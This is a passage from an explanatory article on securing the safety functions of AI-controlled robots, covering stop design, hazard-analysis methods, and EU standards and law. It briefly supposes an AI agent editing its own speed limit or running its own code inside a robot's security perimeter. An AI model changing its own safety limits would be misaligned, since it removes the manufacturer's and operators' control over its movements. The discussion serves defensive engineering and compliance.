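Long and colleagues add a check that estimates whether the robot can still stop upright and otherwise lets it fall with its joints damped. The check wrongly approved 3.89 per cent of the states from which the robot couldn't stop upright, and 99.78 per cent of its approvals were correct. If both figures refer to the same trials, it also caused falls in about a third of the robots that could have stopped upright. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a similar check to trigger the stop before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop upright. This may prevent falls, but both checks are learned programs, so they need the same protection from intruders as any other safety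 software.

Padding needs no computer security. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports falls of a PM01 humanoid after slips, trips and power loss, in which soft protectors reduced the median impact pressure from 19.5 to 11.3 MPa. That is still 1,130 N/cm², several times the pressure limits for a hand. The comparison is rough because the robot fell on the ground and not on a person, but padding doesn't make it safe to stand next to a falling humanoid.

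A four-legged robot has less far to fall. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, the emergency stop button on the company's legged robot switches all joints to high damping, after which the robot may sink to the ground. The company's *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users to allow about 1 m for a stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

Fixed robots can have the same problem. Suppose an arm holds a 20 kg box overhead with a gripper that needs current to stay closed. If the power fails and the box falls 1.5 m, it lands with 294 J of kinetic energy. A gripper held closed by springs would keep hold of the box, and spring-applied brakes would hold the arm in place, but someone would still have to get the box down.

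If a surgical robot freezes with an instrument inside a patient, the instrument stays where it is while the patient breathes or bleeds. If the robot's joints go limp, the instrument may move under its own weight. The robot therefore needs brakes, a way to withdraw the instrument by hand, and a team that can finish the operation without the robot. An attacker who can only trigger stops could still prolong the operation by triggering them repeatedly.

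On such robots, designers have to protect the stop against misuse as well as failure. They could let a remote request cause only a controlled stop and reserve the power cut for a button on or near the robot. But a remote operator then could not override software that ignores the request.

### Choosing protections with cyber-informed engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a method for deciding where physical protections are worth having. It is called cyber-informed engineering, and it starts from the harm that an attacker could cause instead of from the ways of getting in. Lampe, Ohrt and Smith (2025), in *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems*, divide it into four steps:

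1. State the system's purpose and the functions that serve it.
2. List the data each function uses and the order in which things happen.
3. Work out what would happen if an attacker changed, blocked or invented each piece of data.
4. Choose engineering and security measures against the unacceptable results.

A large battery is one example. A program disconnects any battery module that gets too hot, but an attacker could raise the temperature limit high enough for the battery to catch fire. The remedy is a thermostat that disconnects the module independently of the program, set no more than 10 degrees above the program's normal limit. The program still handles fine control, and the thermostat acts only if the program fails.

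Idaho National Laboratory prefers eliminating a danger, substituting something safer or building in an engineered control over relying on written procedures and protective gear. But its database of engineered controls, *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, covers both "physical and algorithmic" measures, so an engineered control may still be software. The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* also states that the method doesn't replace ordinary cybersecurity.

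For the wheeled robot, the third step would quickly identify the stored braking rate, since changing it from 2 to 8 m/s² causes a collision. The counterpart to the thermostat would be a soft bumper with a switch that cuts the motors' power and applies the brakes. If the brakes take 0.1 s to act and then slow the robot at 2 m/s², a bumper that can compress by 10 cm gives the robot enough room to stop from speeds up to about 0.46 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, the bumper would have to compress by 71 cm. A mechanical overspeed switch, like those in lifts, could cut the power above 0.46 m/s and let the software choose any lower speed.

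This method suits a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse better than one that is supposed to do whatever its owner asks. The first step requires a complete list of the robot's functions, which doesn't exist for a general-purpose robot. Its designers can still list the physical quantities that injure people, such as speed, force and height, without knowing every task. But some hazards, such as a robot putting detergent in a coffee maker, don't depend on quantities like these.

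Lampe and colleagues' examples also have an acceptable state to fall back on. In one of them, the worst acceptable result of an attack is that a site loses its local power system and runs on the public grid. A wheeled robot has a similar fallback because it can stand still without power. A walking humanoid would fall, so it needs an overhead support or enough distance from people to fall without hitting them.

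In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, the roboticist Melonee Wise says that mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, but people want humanoids because they can handle objects. Any fixed limit on a humanoid's speed or strength applies to every task, even when nobody is nearby.

Designers can sometimes use small motors in a robot that works next to people by having a fixed hoist behind a fence lift the heavy parts. A two-speed gearbox that someone has to shift by hand would let a robot move fast in a locked warehouse at night and slowly during the day, provided people remember to shift it back in the morning.

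Some tasks require more force than a safe hardware limit allows. An arm that can push with no more than 140 N, the clamping limit for a hand, can hold up about 14 kg, including its own weight, which is enough for washing dishes. But a robot that helps a 70 kg patient out of bed has to lift with nearly 700 N. Any motor and gears that can lift with that force can also press the patient against the bed frame with it, so the robot has to rely on sensors and software to tell lifting from pressing.

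## Engineering safety and security separately or together, and what standards and law require

A robot that lifts patients depends on software for its safety, so its manufacturer has to show that the software works and that nobody can tamper with it. Usually, functional safety engineers make sure safety functions, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop, keep working when parts fail, and a separate group of security engineers keeps intruders out. Each group has its own standards, tests and vocabulary, and engineers disagree about how much of the work the two should share.

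### Why a failure rate can't describe an attacker

Functional safety developed around parts that wear out. A manufacturer can test thousands of relays, count how many stick, and estimate the failure rate of others like them. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related controls of machines, uses such rates to sort safety functions into performance levels from a to e. The levels are based only on dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when needed. Level d means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour.

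Suppose the wheeled robot's protective stop needs a laser scanner, a safety controller and a brake circuit, with dangerous failure rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The stop fails if any of them fails, so its rate is the sum, 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within level d. One robot running continuously would average about 190 years before a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would have two or three such failures a year, at unrelated times and places.

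Adding attacks to this sum would require an intrusion rate, which nobody can measure by testing scanners. The rate depends on what attackers want, and it can jump overnight when a researcher publishes a flaw. If an intruder compromised each robot once in 1,000 years on average, that would add about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the total of 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ would still be within level d. But this average doesn't show whether robots are compromised separately or together. In a fleet of 1,000, it could mean that an intruder takes over one robot each year, or all 1,000 on the same afternoon once in 1,000 years.

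Redundancy has the same problem. Like the two sensors in the first section, two independent stop channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million. Functional safety engineers know that heat or a bad power supply can affect both, so they assume that a small share of failures, written *β*, is common to the two channels. With *β* = 2 per cent, the figure behind ISO 13849-1's simplified method, the chance that both fail is

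> 0.02 × 0.001 + (0.98 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000021,

or about one in 48,000. So even a little dependence makes the pair 21 times worse. If both channels run the same program and it has an exploitable flaw, an attacker can defeat both of them on any demand they choose. Different programs on different processors would force the attacker to find two flaws, which is a real improvement, but not one that anybody can express as one in a million.

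Safety and security engineering differ less in how they treat software mistakes. A programming error doesn't wear out and has no failure rate that a supplier can look up, so functional safety standards prescribe methods of design, review and testing, with stricter methods for higher safety levels. Security standards take a similar approach. Engineers can therefore handle faults and attacks in one process, even though the lack of a failure rate keeps them from combining the two into one number.

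Safety and security are harder to reconcile on how long an analysis stays valid. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, a consultancy's guide for machine builders, describes classic machine safety as "mostly static over the service life" and protection against tampering as "highly dynamic". If a robot's brakes and software are unchanged after four years, a safety engineer can largely rely on the old analysis, but a security engineer can't, because someone may since have found a way into the same software.

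### Separate analyses behind a perimeter

IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, makes the case for keeping safety and security engineering separate. Security engineers first create a "security environment", an area in which their protections are in place and effective. Safety engineers then analyse the machine inside it, assuming that those protections work. Neither group's measures may undermine the other's.

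A good argument for this division is that security engineers can deal with a new flaw without anyone having to redo the braking calculation. Whether the wheeled robot can stop within 0.5625 m has a definite answer that doesn't change when someone finds a flaw in a firewall. Each group also does the work it knows how to do. A specialist in brake wear is unlikely to be good at finding flaws in a Bluetooth service, and a security specialist is at least as unlikely to be good at analyzing brake wear.

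Under this arrangement, the safety engineers prove the conditional claim, that the robot is safe if the trusted base is intact, and the security engineers keep the base intact.

But both groups can fail to check the assumption. A safety engineer who knows that changing the stored braking rate from 2 to 8 m/s² causes a collision may not know who can write to that memory, while a security engineer who does know may see the rate as just one number among 400 others. A breach of the perimeter is also hard to notice from inside. Engineers at Petro Rabigh had not noticed one when they restarted the plant after Triton's first shutdown.

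IEC TR 63069's approach suits an AI-controlled robot far better when the perimeter surrounds only an isolated safety layer, with its sensors and its path to the motors, than when it surrounds the whole robot. A perimeter around the whole robot also encloses the AI controller, so an agent that writes and runs its own code operates inside it with a network connection. Leaving the controller outside makes the assumption much easier to defend.

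### Security as a premise of the safety case

Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud summed up the opposing position in the title of their 2013 paper, *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*. They asked how an existing safety case would have to change to take security into account. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

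Here is what that could mean for the wheeled robot:

| Claim | Ordinary evidence | Extra evidence needed against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The stored braking rate is 2 m/s² | Someone checked it at installation | Nobody without authority can change it, and the robot records every change |
| The scanner detects people | Tests with people and dummies | Tests with interfering light, or a second kind of sensor |
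| The two stop channels fail independently | Separate wiring and power supplies | No shared program, password or update server |
| The brakes act within 0.1 s | Timing tests under normal load | Timing tests while another program uses up shared resources |

Their best argument is that a safety case is incomplete if it never mentions intruders, because they can make its premises false. A safety case concludes that the robot will be acceptably safe in use, and that conclusion depends on every row of the table holding throughout the robot's life. A wrong braking rate puts the person in front of the robot in the same danger whether a technician mistyped it or an intruder changed it. Writing the premise down also means that somebody has to supply evidence for it, which addresses the weakness of the perimeter.

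The drawback is that the manufacturer has to keep renewing part of the evidence in the safety case. Brake tests from last year are still somewhat useful, but last year's search for software flaws is much less so. Writers under time pressure may also put "the network is secure" in a box without supporting it, which leaves safety dependent on the perimeter again despite the extra documentation.

A simpler robot needs less of this evidence. For example, if gears set its top speed, the only security evidence needed for the claim about speed is a reason to think that nobody will open the gearbox.

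### One hazard analysis for accidents and attacks

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, and William Young proposed going further and analysing accidents and attacks together. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts start with the losses they must prevent, such as an injury, and work out which states of the machine could lead to them. They then diagram the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives, and examine how each command could become dangerous. They look for causes, including attacks, only after these steps.

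For the wheeled robot's braking command, the analysis might begin like this:

| What goes wrong | Possible accident | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't brake when it should | Dirt on the scanner | A forged "zone clear" message |
| It brakes when it shouldn't, and its load topples | A reflection that looks like a person | A false reading timed for a sharp turn |
| It brakes too late | An overloaded processor | A program that overloads the processor on purpose |
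| It releases the brakes too soon | A loose wire | A forged release command |

Accidents and attacks have different causes, but many of the remedies are the same. For example, a reserved processor core keeps the braking on time whether the overload is accidental or malicious. Starting from the possible harm also makes the analysis manageable, because a team can list the commands that would make a robot hurt someone, at least if the robot has a limited job, but cannot list every way to break into it. Idaho National Laboratory's cyber-informed engineering also starts from harm, for much the same reason.

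STPA-Sec quickly finds the braking rate but not the faulty line of code that lets a stranger change it, so someone still has to test the code. It also gives no likelihoods, so a manufacturer with a long list of dangerous commands can't tell which to deal with first. It needs people who understand both safety and security, or at least two groups willing to work together in person for several weeks.

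These positions are surprisingly compatible. A team could use a joint analysis to find the data and commands that matter, record in the safety case what must be true of them, and then give the security engineers a perimeter to defend. It shouldn't start with the perimeter and never check what the safety analysis requires of it, though that is the cheapest option and probably the most common.

### Patching software that someone has certified

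The demands of safety and security conflict once robots are in use, whether a company analyses the two together or separately. A safety assessment applies to a particular version of the software, so after a change engineers have to work out what it could affect, repeat the relevant tests and sometimes go back to the assessor. But security engineers want fixes installed within a week. If the checks take three months, every robot runs for that long with a flaw that attackers can read about.

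Safety engineers have reasons beyond paperwork to be cautious about updates. In March 2008, someone installed an update on a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. Brian Krebs reported in The Washington Post that the update reset data on the control network, the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water, and the reactor shut down for 48 hours. Nothing dangerous happened, but the shutdown was expensive, and it revealed that the two networks were connected. On a robot, a patch might only make a safety program slower. Taking an extra 10 milliseconds to check a message reduces the wheeled robot's margin by 1.5 cm, which its designers can allow for, but an extra 200 milliseconds would use up the whole margin.

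Most flaws appear in the network services, the operating system and the other large programs around the AI controller. If the safety layer is isolated from these, the manufacturer can patch them every week without touching the certified software. The conflict then remains only for flaws in the safety layer itself. For those, the owner can sometimes block access to the flaw while the tests run, for example by disconnecting the remote service box.

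European law restricts security patches less than some manufacturers fear. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A digital change can qualify, but only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. A security patch from the manufacturer will rarely meet all of these conditions.

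A new AI model might. Suppose a company buys a robot that stacks boxes and installs a model that lets it use a saw. If the robot now needs a light curtain wired into its safety controls, and the manufacturer never planned for this, the company becomes the manufacturer in law. (A private owner who does this at home, for personal use, doesn't.)

### Locking people out in an emergency

Security engineers protect important controls with passwords and lock an account after several wrong attempts. A technician trying to stop an arm that is pressing a colleague against a wall may well mistype the password, and repeated mistakes would lock them out.

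The usual solution is to let anyone press the emergency stop, but allow only an authorised person to restart the robot or change its settings. The Machinery Regulation requires the emergency stop to be "available and operational at all times, regardless of the operating mode". IEC 62443-3-3, a security standard for industrial control systems, forbids locking accounts that people need for essential functions, even temporarily.

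This works well when stopping is safe, but it doesn't free the person pinned against the wall. Someone has to release the brakes or move the arm to free them, and an attacker could use the same command to drop the arm on someone. The right protection here is a release lever on the arm itself rather than a password, because anyone in the room can use the lever but an intruder on the network can't.

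A radio emergency stop is harder to design. If the robot obeys a stop signal from any sender, anyone within radio range can halt it, and a halted humanoid may fall. If it accepts only signals authenticated with a valid cryptographic key, an expired key could block a real emergency stop. One solution is for the safety controller to send an authenticated "carry on" message several times a second, and for the robot to stop when the messages cease. An expired key then causes an unnecessary stop instead of a missed one. An attacker can still stop the robot by jamming the radio, so it must be able to stop without hurting anyone.

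### What the international standards require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and many industry-specific standards derive from it. Since its 2010 edition, it has required the hazard analysis to include reasonably foreseeable "malevolent or unauthorised action". If the analysis finds such a threat, the standard recommends a separate threat analysis and refers readers to other standards, including IEC 62443, for the details. A safety engineer may therefore comply by noting the threat and passing it to a colleague, which is close to the perimeter approach.

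The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial automation. It has separate parts for how suppliers develop products (4-1), for components (4-2) and for whole systems (3-3), and it divides a plant into zones joined by controlled connections. Its four security levels describe the attacker that a zone should withstand:

1. someone who causes a breach casually or by accident
2. a deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills
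3. an attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems
4. a similar attacker with extensive resources and strong motivation.

Unlike a performance level, which gives a number of failures per hour, a security level describes an attacker, so a manufacturer can't convert security level 3 into 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Even if a safety layer's proof covers every command, somebody still has to decide which attacker its trusted base must withstand.

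Robots have their own safety standard, ISO 10218-1, which now covers cybersecurity. The February 2025 edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has one clause on cybersecurity in the robot's design (5.1.16) and another on cybersecurity in the instruction handbook (7.5.11). The design clause takes up less than a page, while the clauses on safety functions, stopping and limiting the robot's movement fill more than ten. The standard therefore includes security as part of robot safety but leaves most of the detailed work to other documents.

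Companies follow all of these standards voluntarily unless a contract or a law obliges them to.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union has turned some of this into a legal duty. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, "Protection against corruption", requires the following:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
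- Manufacturers must see that safety-critical software and data are "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption".
- The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to show this information at any time.
- The machine must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software or configuration.

Section 1.2.1 adds that, where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". It also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the operators nor the machine may change settings or rules if the change could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. An AI agent that can edit its own speed limit would violate this rule even if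 it never made an edit.

In effect, the Regulation adopts the position of Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud for machines. A manufacturer can't meet the safety requirements by assuming that nobody will attack, but the Regulation doesn't require protection against every attacker. The words "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" are open to interpretation. An attacker who uses a default password printed in the manual, as on the MiR robots, is plainly foreseeable. A well-funded team exploiting a flaw that nobody else knows about is a harder case. Under Annex III, if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, manufacturers must come as close to it as possible.

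The wording also favors manufacturers with a good safety layer, because the duty to protect software applies to software that is critical for meeting the safety requirements. If a manufacturer can show that the safety layer keeps people safe whatever the AI controller requests, it can reasonably argue that the AI controller isn't critical in this sense and that the safety layer needs the strictest protection. That argument fails if both run on one computer with one administrator account. This is an inference from the text, and no court or authority has tested it yet.

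The requirements cover false sensor readings less clearly. Section 1.1.9 concerns software, data and hardware that transmits signals or data, so it covers an intruder who changes a reading on its way to the safety layer. Pointing a laser at the scanner doesn't corrupt any of these in the ordinary sense. But section 1.2.1 refers to "intended and unintended external influences", which seems broad enough to include the laser if the attack is foreseeable.

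The requirement to keep evidence would help an investigator who suspects after an accident that someone altered the braking rate, because there would be a record of changes to the configuration. The control system must also be able to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years. An intruder with root access to a computer may be able to delete logs kept on it.

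One rule is a poor fit for general-purpose robots. Control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". A warehouse robot has a defined task, but a household humanoid meant to do whatever its owner asks has either no defined task or one so broad that the rule hardly restricts it.

### Who checks the robot

For most machines, the manufacturer does its own assessment and signs a declaration. The Regulation requires an outside body, called a notified body, when machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. This affects AI-controlled robots differently depending on their design:

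| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A robot with a learned AI controller and a conventional built-in safety layer | The manufacturer |
| A robot with a built-in, self-evolving learned system that performs a safety function | A notified body, for that system |
| A self-evolving learned safety component sold separately | A notified body |
| A conventional safety controller sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |

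The law thus gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety layer. Makers of humanoids may not have that choice, because stopping a humanoid safely can depend on a learned balance controller. It is unclear whether a model that stops changing after training counts as "self-evolving". According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four trade associations complained that nobody had settled what these categories mean.

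The last row could cause problems for manufacturers in January 2027. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has listed in the Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows one can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reported on 21 October 2026 that the first list under the Regulation was still in preparation and due before the end of the year. The list is likely to include most standards from the old Directive, some with restrictions where they don't cover the new duties. The Commission's example is a standard for two-roll mills that process plastics and rubber, which might be listed with restrictions for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1. If the standards for safety controllers are listed with the same restrictions, manufacturers of those controllers may have to use a notified body for products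 that they could previously assess themselves.

Under the Regulation, a certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme also counts as evidence of compliance with both sections, as far as the certificate covers them.

### The missing standard, EN 50742

The European standards body CENELEC is writing EN 50742, "Protection against corruption", to explain how to meet these duties. Its purpose, according to *Safety of Machinery*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, is to prevent "accidental and intentional (including malicious) corruption" that leads to hazardous situations. According to a note in CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the standard does not cover the safety of control systems, so manufacturers also need functional safety standards.

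On 5 October 2026, the final draft was with the national standards bodies for the last vote, according to IBF Solutions. The legal presumption begins only when the Commission lists the standard in the Official Journal, not when the standard is published. Some manufacturers will therefore probably have to meet section 1.1.9 for a while without a listed standard to follow.

Under the draft, manufacturers first identify the software, data and connections that could disable a safety function. They judge how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how much time the attacker would have. They then use these judgments to assign each safety function a level from SRSL0, for completely isolated networks, to SRSL3, where an attack is highly probable. Companies that already use IEC 62443 may follow that series instead.

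The draft is a compromise between safety and security engineering. It still rates each safety function, as machine builders do, but replaces the failure rate with a judgement about the attacker. It also requires fewer protections for a function that nobody can reach. A weak point is that manufacturers judge the exposure of their own products. Somebody also has to notice later changes, such as a service box that an owner adds after two years, because they can mean that a network no longer qualifies as SRSL0.

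IBF Solutions' summary of the standard lists checksums among the cryptographic methods for detecting altered messages. Ordinary checksums don't stop an attacker from altering messages undetected, so manufacturers who read only the summary should look for methods that use a secret key or a digital signature.

### Have later changes delayed the duties?

The duties in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 still begin on 20 January 2027. The main amendment so far, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is part of a package that simplifies the rules on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and does not change either section or the starting date.

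The amendment changes where the rules for high-risk AI in machines will appear. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the manufacturer of an AI system for detecting people, for instance, might otherwise have faced overlapping requirements from the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include robustness and cybersecurity. According to the amendment's introduction, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. Under that reading, an AI controller that only moves boxes isn't a safety component, even if its commands could be dangerous.

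Some manufacturers wanted more time to comply. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), from the machine-tool industry's association and its allies, warns that companies may interpret the new requirements differently because they overlap with other laws. The associations proposed a delay of nearly eleven months, to 11 December 2027, and put the cost of compliance at over a million euros per product platform, though they have an interest in a high estimate. The European Trade Union Confederation had objected to an earlier version of the request in November 2025, arguing that the dangers of remote access weren't new and that companies that had done nothing so far wouldn't use the extra time either.

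The unions have the stronger argument for dangerous machines, because attacks can happen before the standard is available. But the associations are right that without a listed standard, a small manufacturer will find it hard to know when it has done enough to meet its duty.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The date the associations wanted comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Their remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then come to market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years.

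The Act is wider than the Machinery Regulation because it protects the whole product, including its camera images and passwords, whether or not a flaw could make the robot move. It contributes to a robot's physical safety mainly through the updates it requires. An unpatched Bluetooth flaw in a humanoid would create a legal problem for the manufacturer as well as a danger to the owner.

The conflict over patches also arises under the Act, because products must install security updates automatically by default where appropriate. The Act's introduction makes an exception for industrial settings, where an automatic update could interfere with operations. There is no such general exception for home robots, although an update that restarts a robot's safety layer while it is carrying a kettle would be no less dangerous. The manufacturer should at least make the robot put the kettle down before updating.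 Where possible, manufacturers must also deliver security updates separately from new features, which lets safety engineers check a small correction without assessing a new way of walking at the same time.

### Robots outside the rules

Each rule has gaps:

| Rule | Robots or parts outside it |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Protections with no electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as an end stop |
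| IEC 62443 | Robots outside industrial automation, such as those in homes |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Robots that aren't industrial, including household and most service robots |
| Machinery Regulation | Robots specially designed for the military or police, or for temporary research use in laboratories; approved road vehicles; household appliances under the EU's low-voltage or radio rules |
| EN 50742 (final draft) | Machines installed before its publication |
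| Cyber Resilience Act | Medical devices, approved road vehicles, certified aircraft and products made only for defence or national security |

The gap for household appliances matters most for AI-controlled robots. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is a household appliance under the radio rules, so sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 don't apply to it. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry is also a "household appliance". The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, fills part of the gap. Its factors for judging whether a consumer product is safe include protection against malicious third parties, if interference by them could affect the product's safety.

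The research exception would cover an arm that a university builds for one experiment, but probably not a commercial humanoid such as the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells to many laboratories, where it stays for years.

The legal requirements also depend on when a robot first reached the EU market. The Machinery Regulation lets dealers go on selling machines that reached it under the old Directive before 20 January 2027, and owners don't have to upgrade the ones they have. A robot of the same model that first reaches the market in February 2027 has to comply. A warehouse could therefore have two robots that look identical, and the law would require a record of changes to safety settings for only the second.

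Requirements also vary by location. The Machinery Regulation applies in Northern Ireland, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly, while the rest of the United Kingdom has its own machinery rules. Manufacturers that sell across Europe may build every robot to the stricter requirements because making two versions costs more than making one, but owners in places without those requirements can't count on it.
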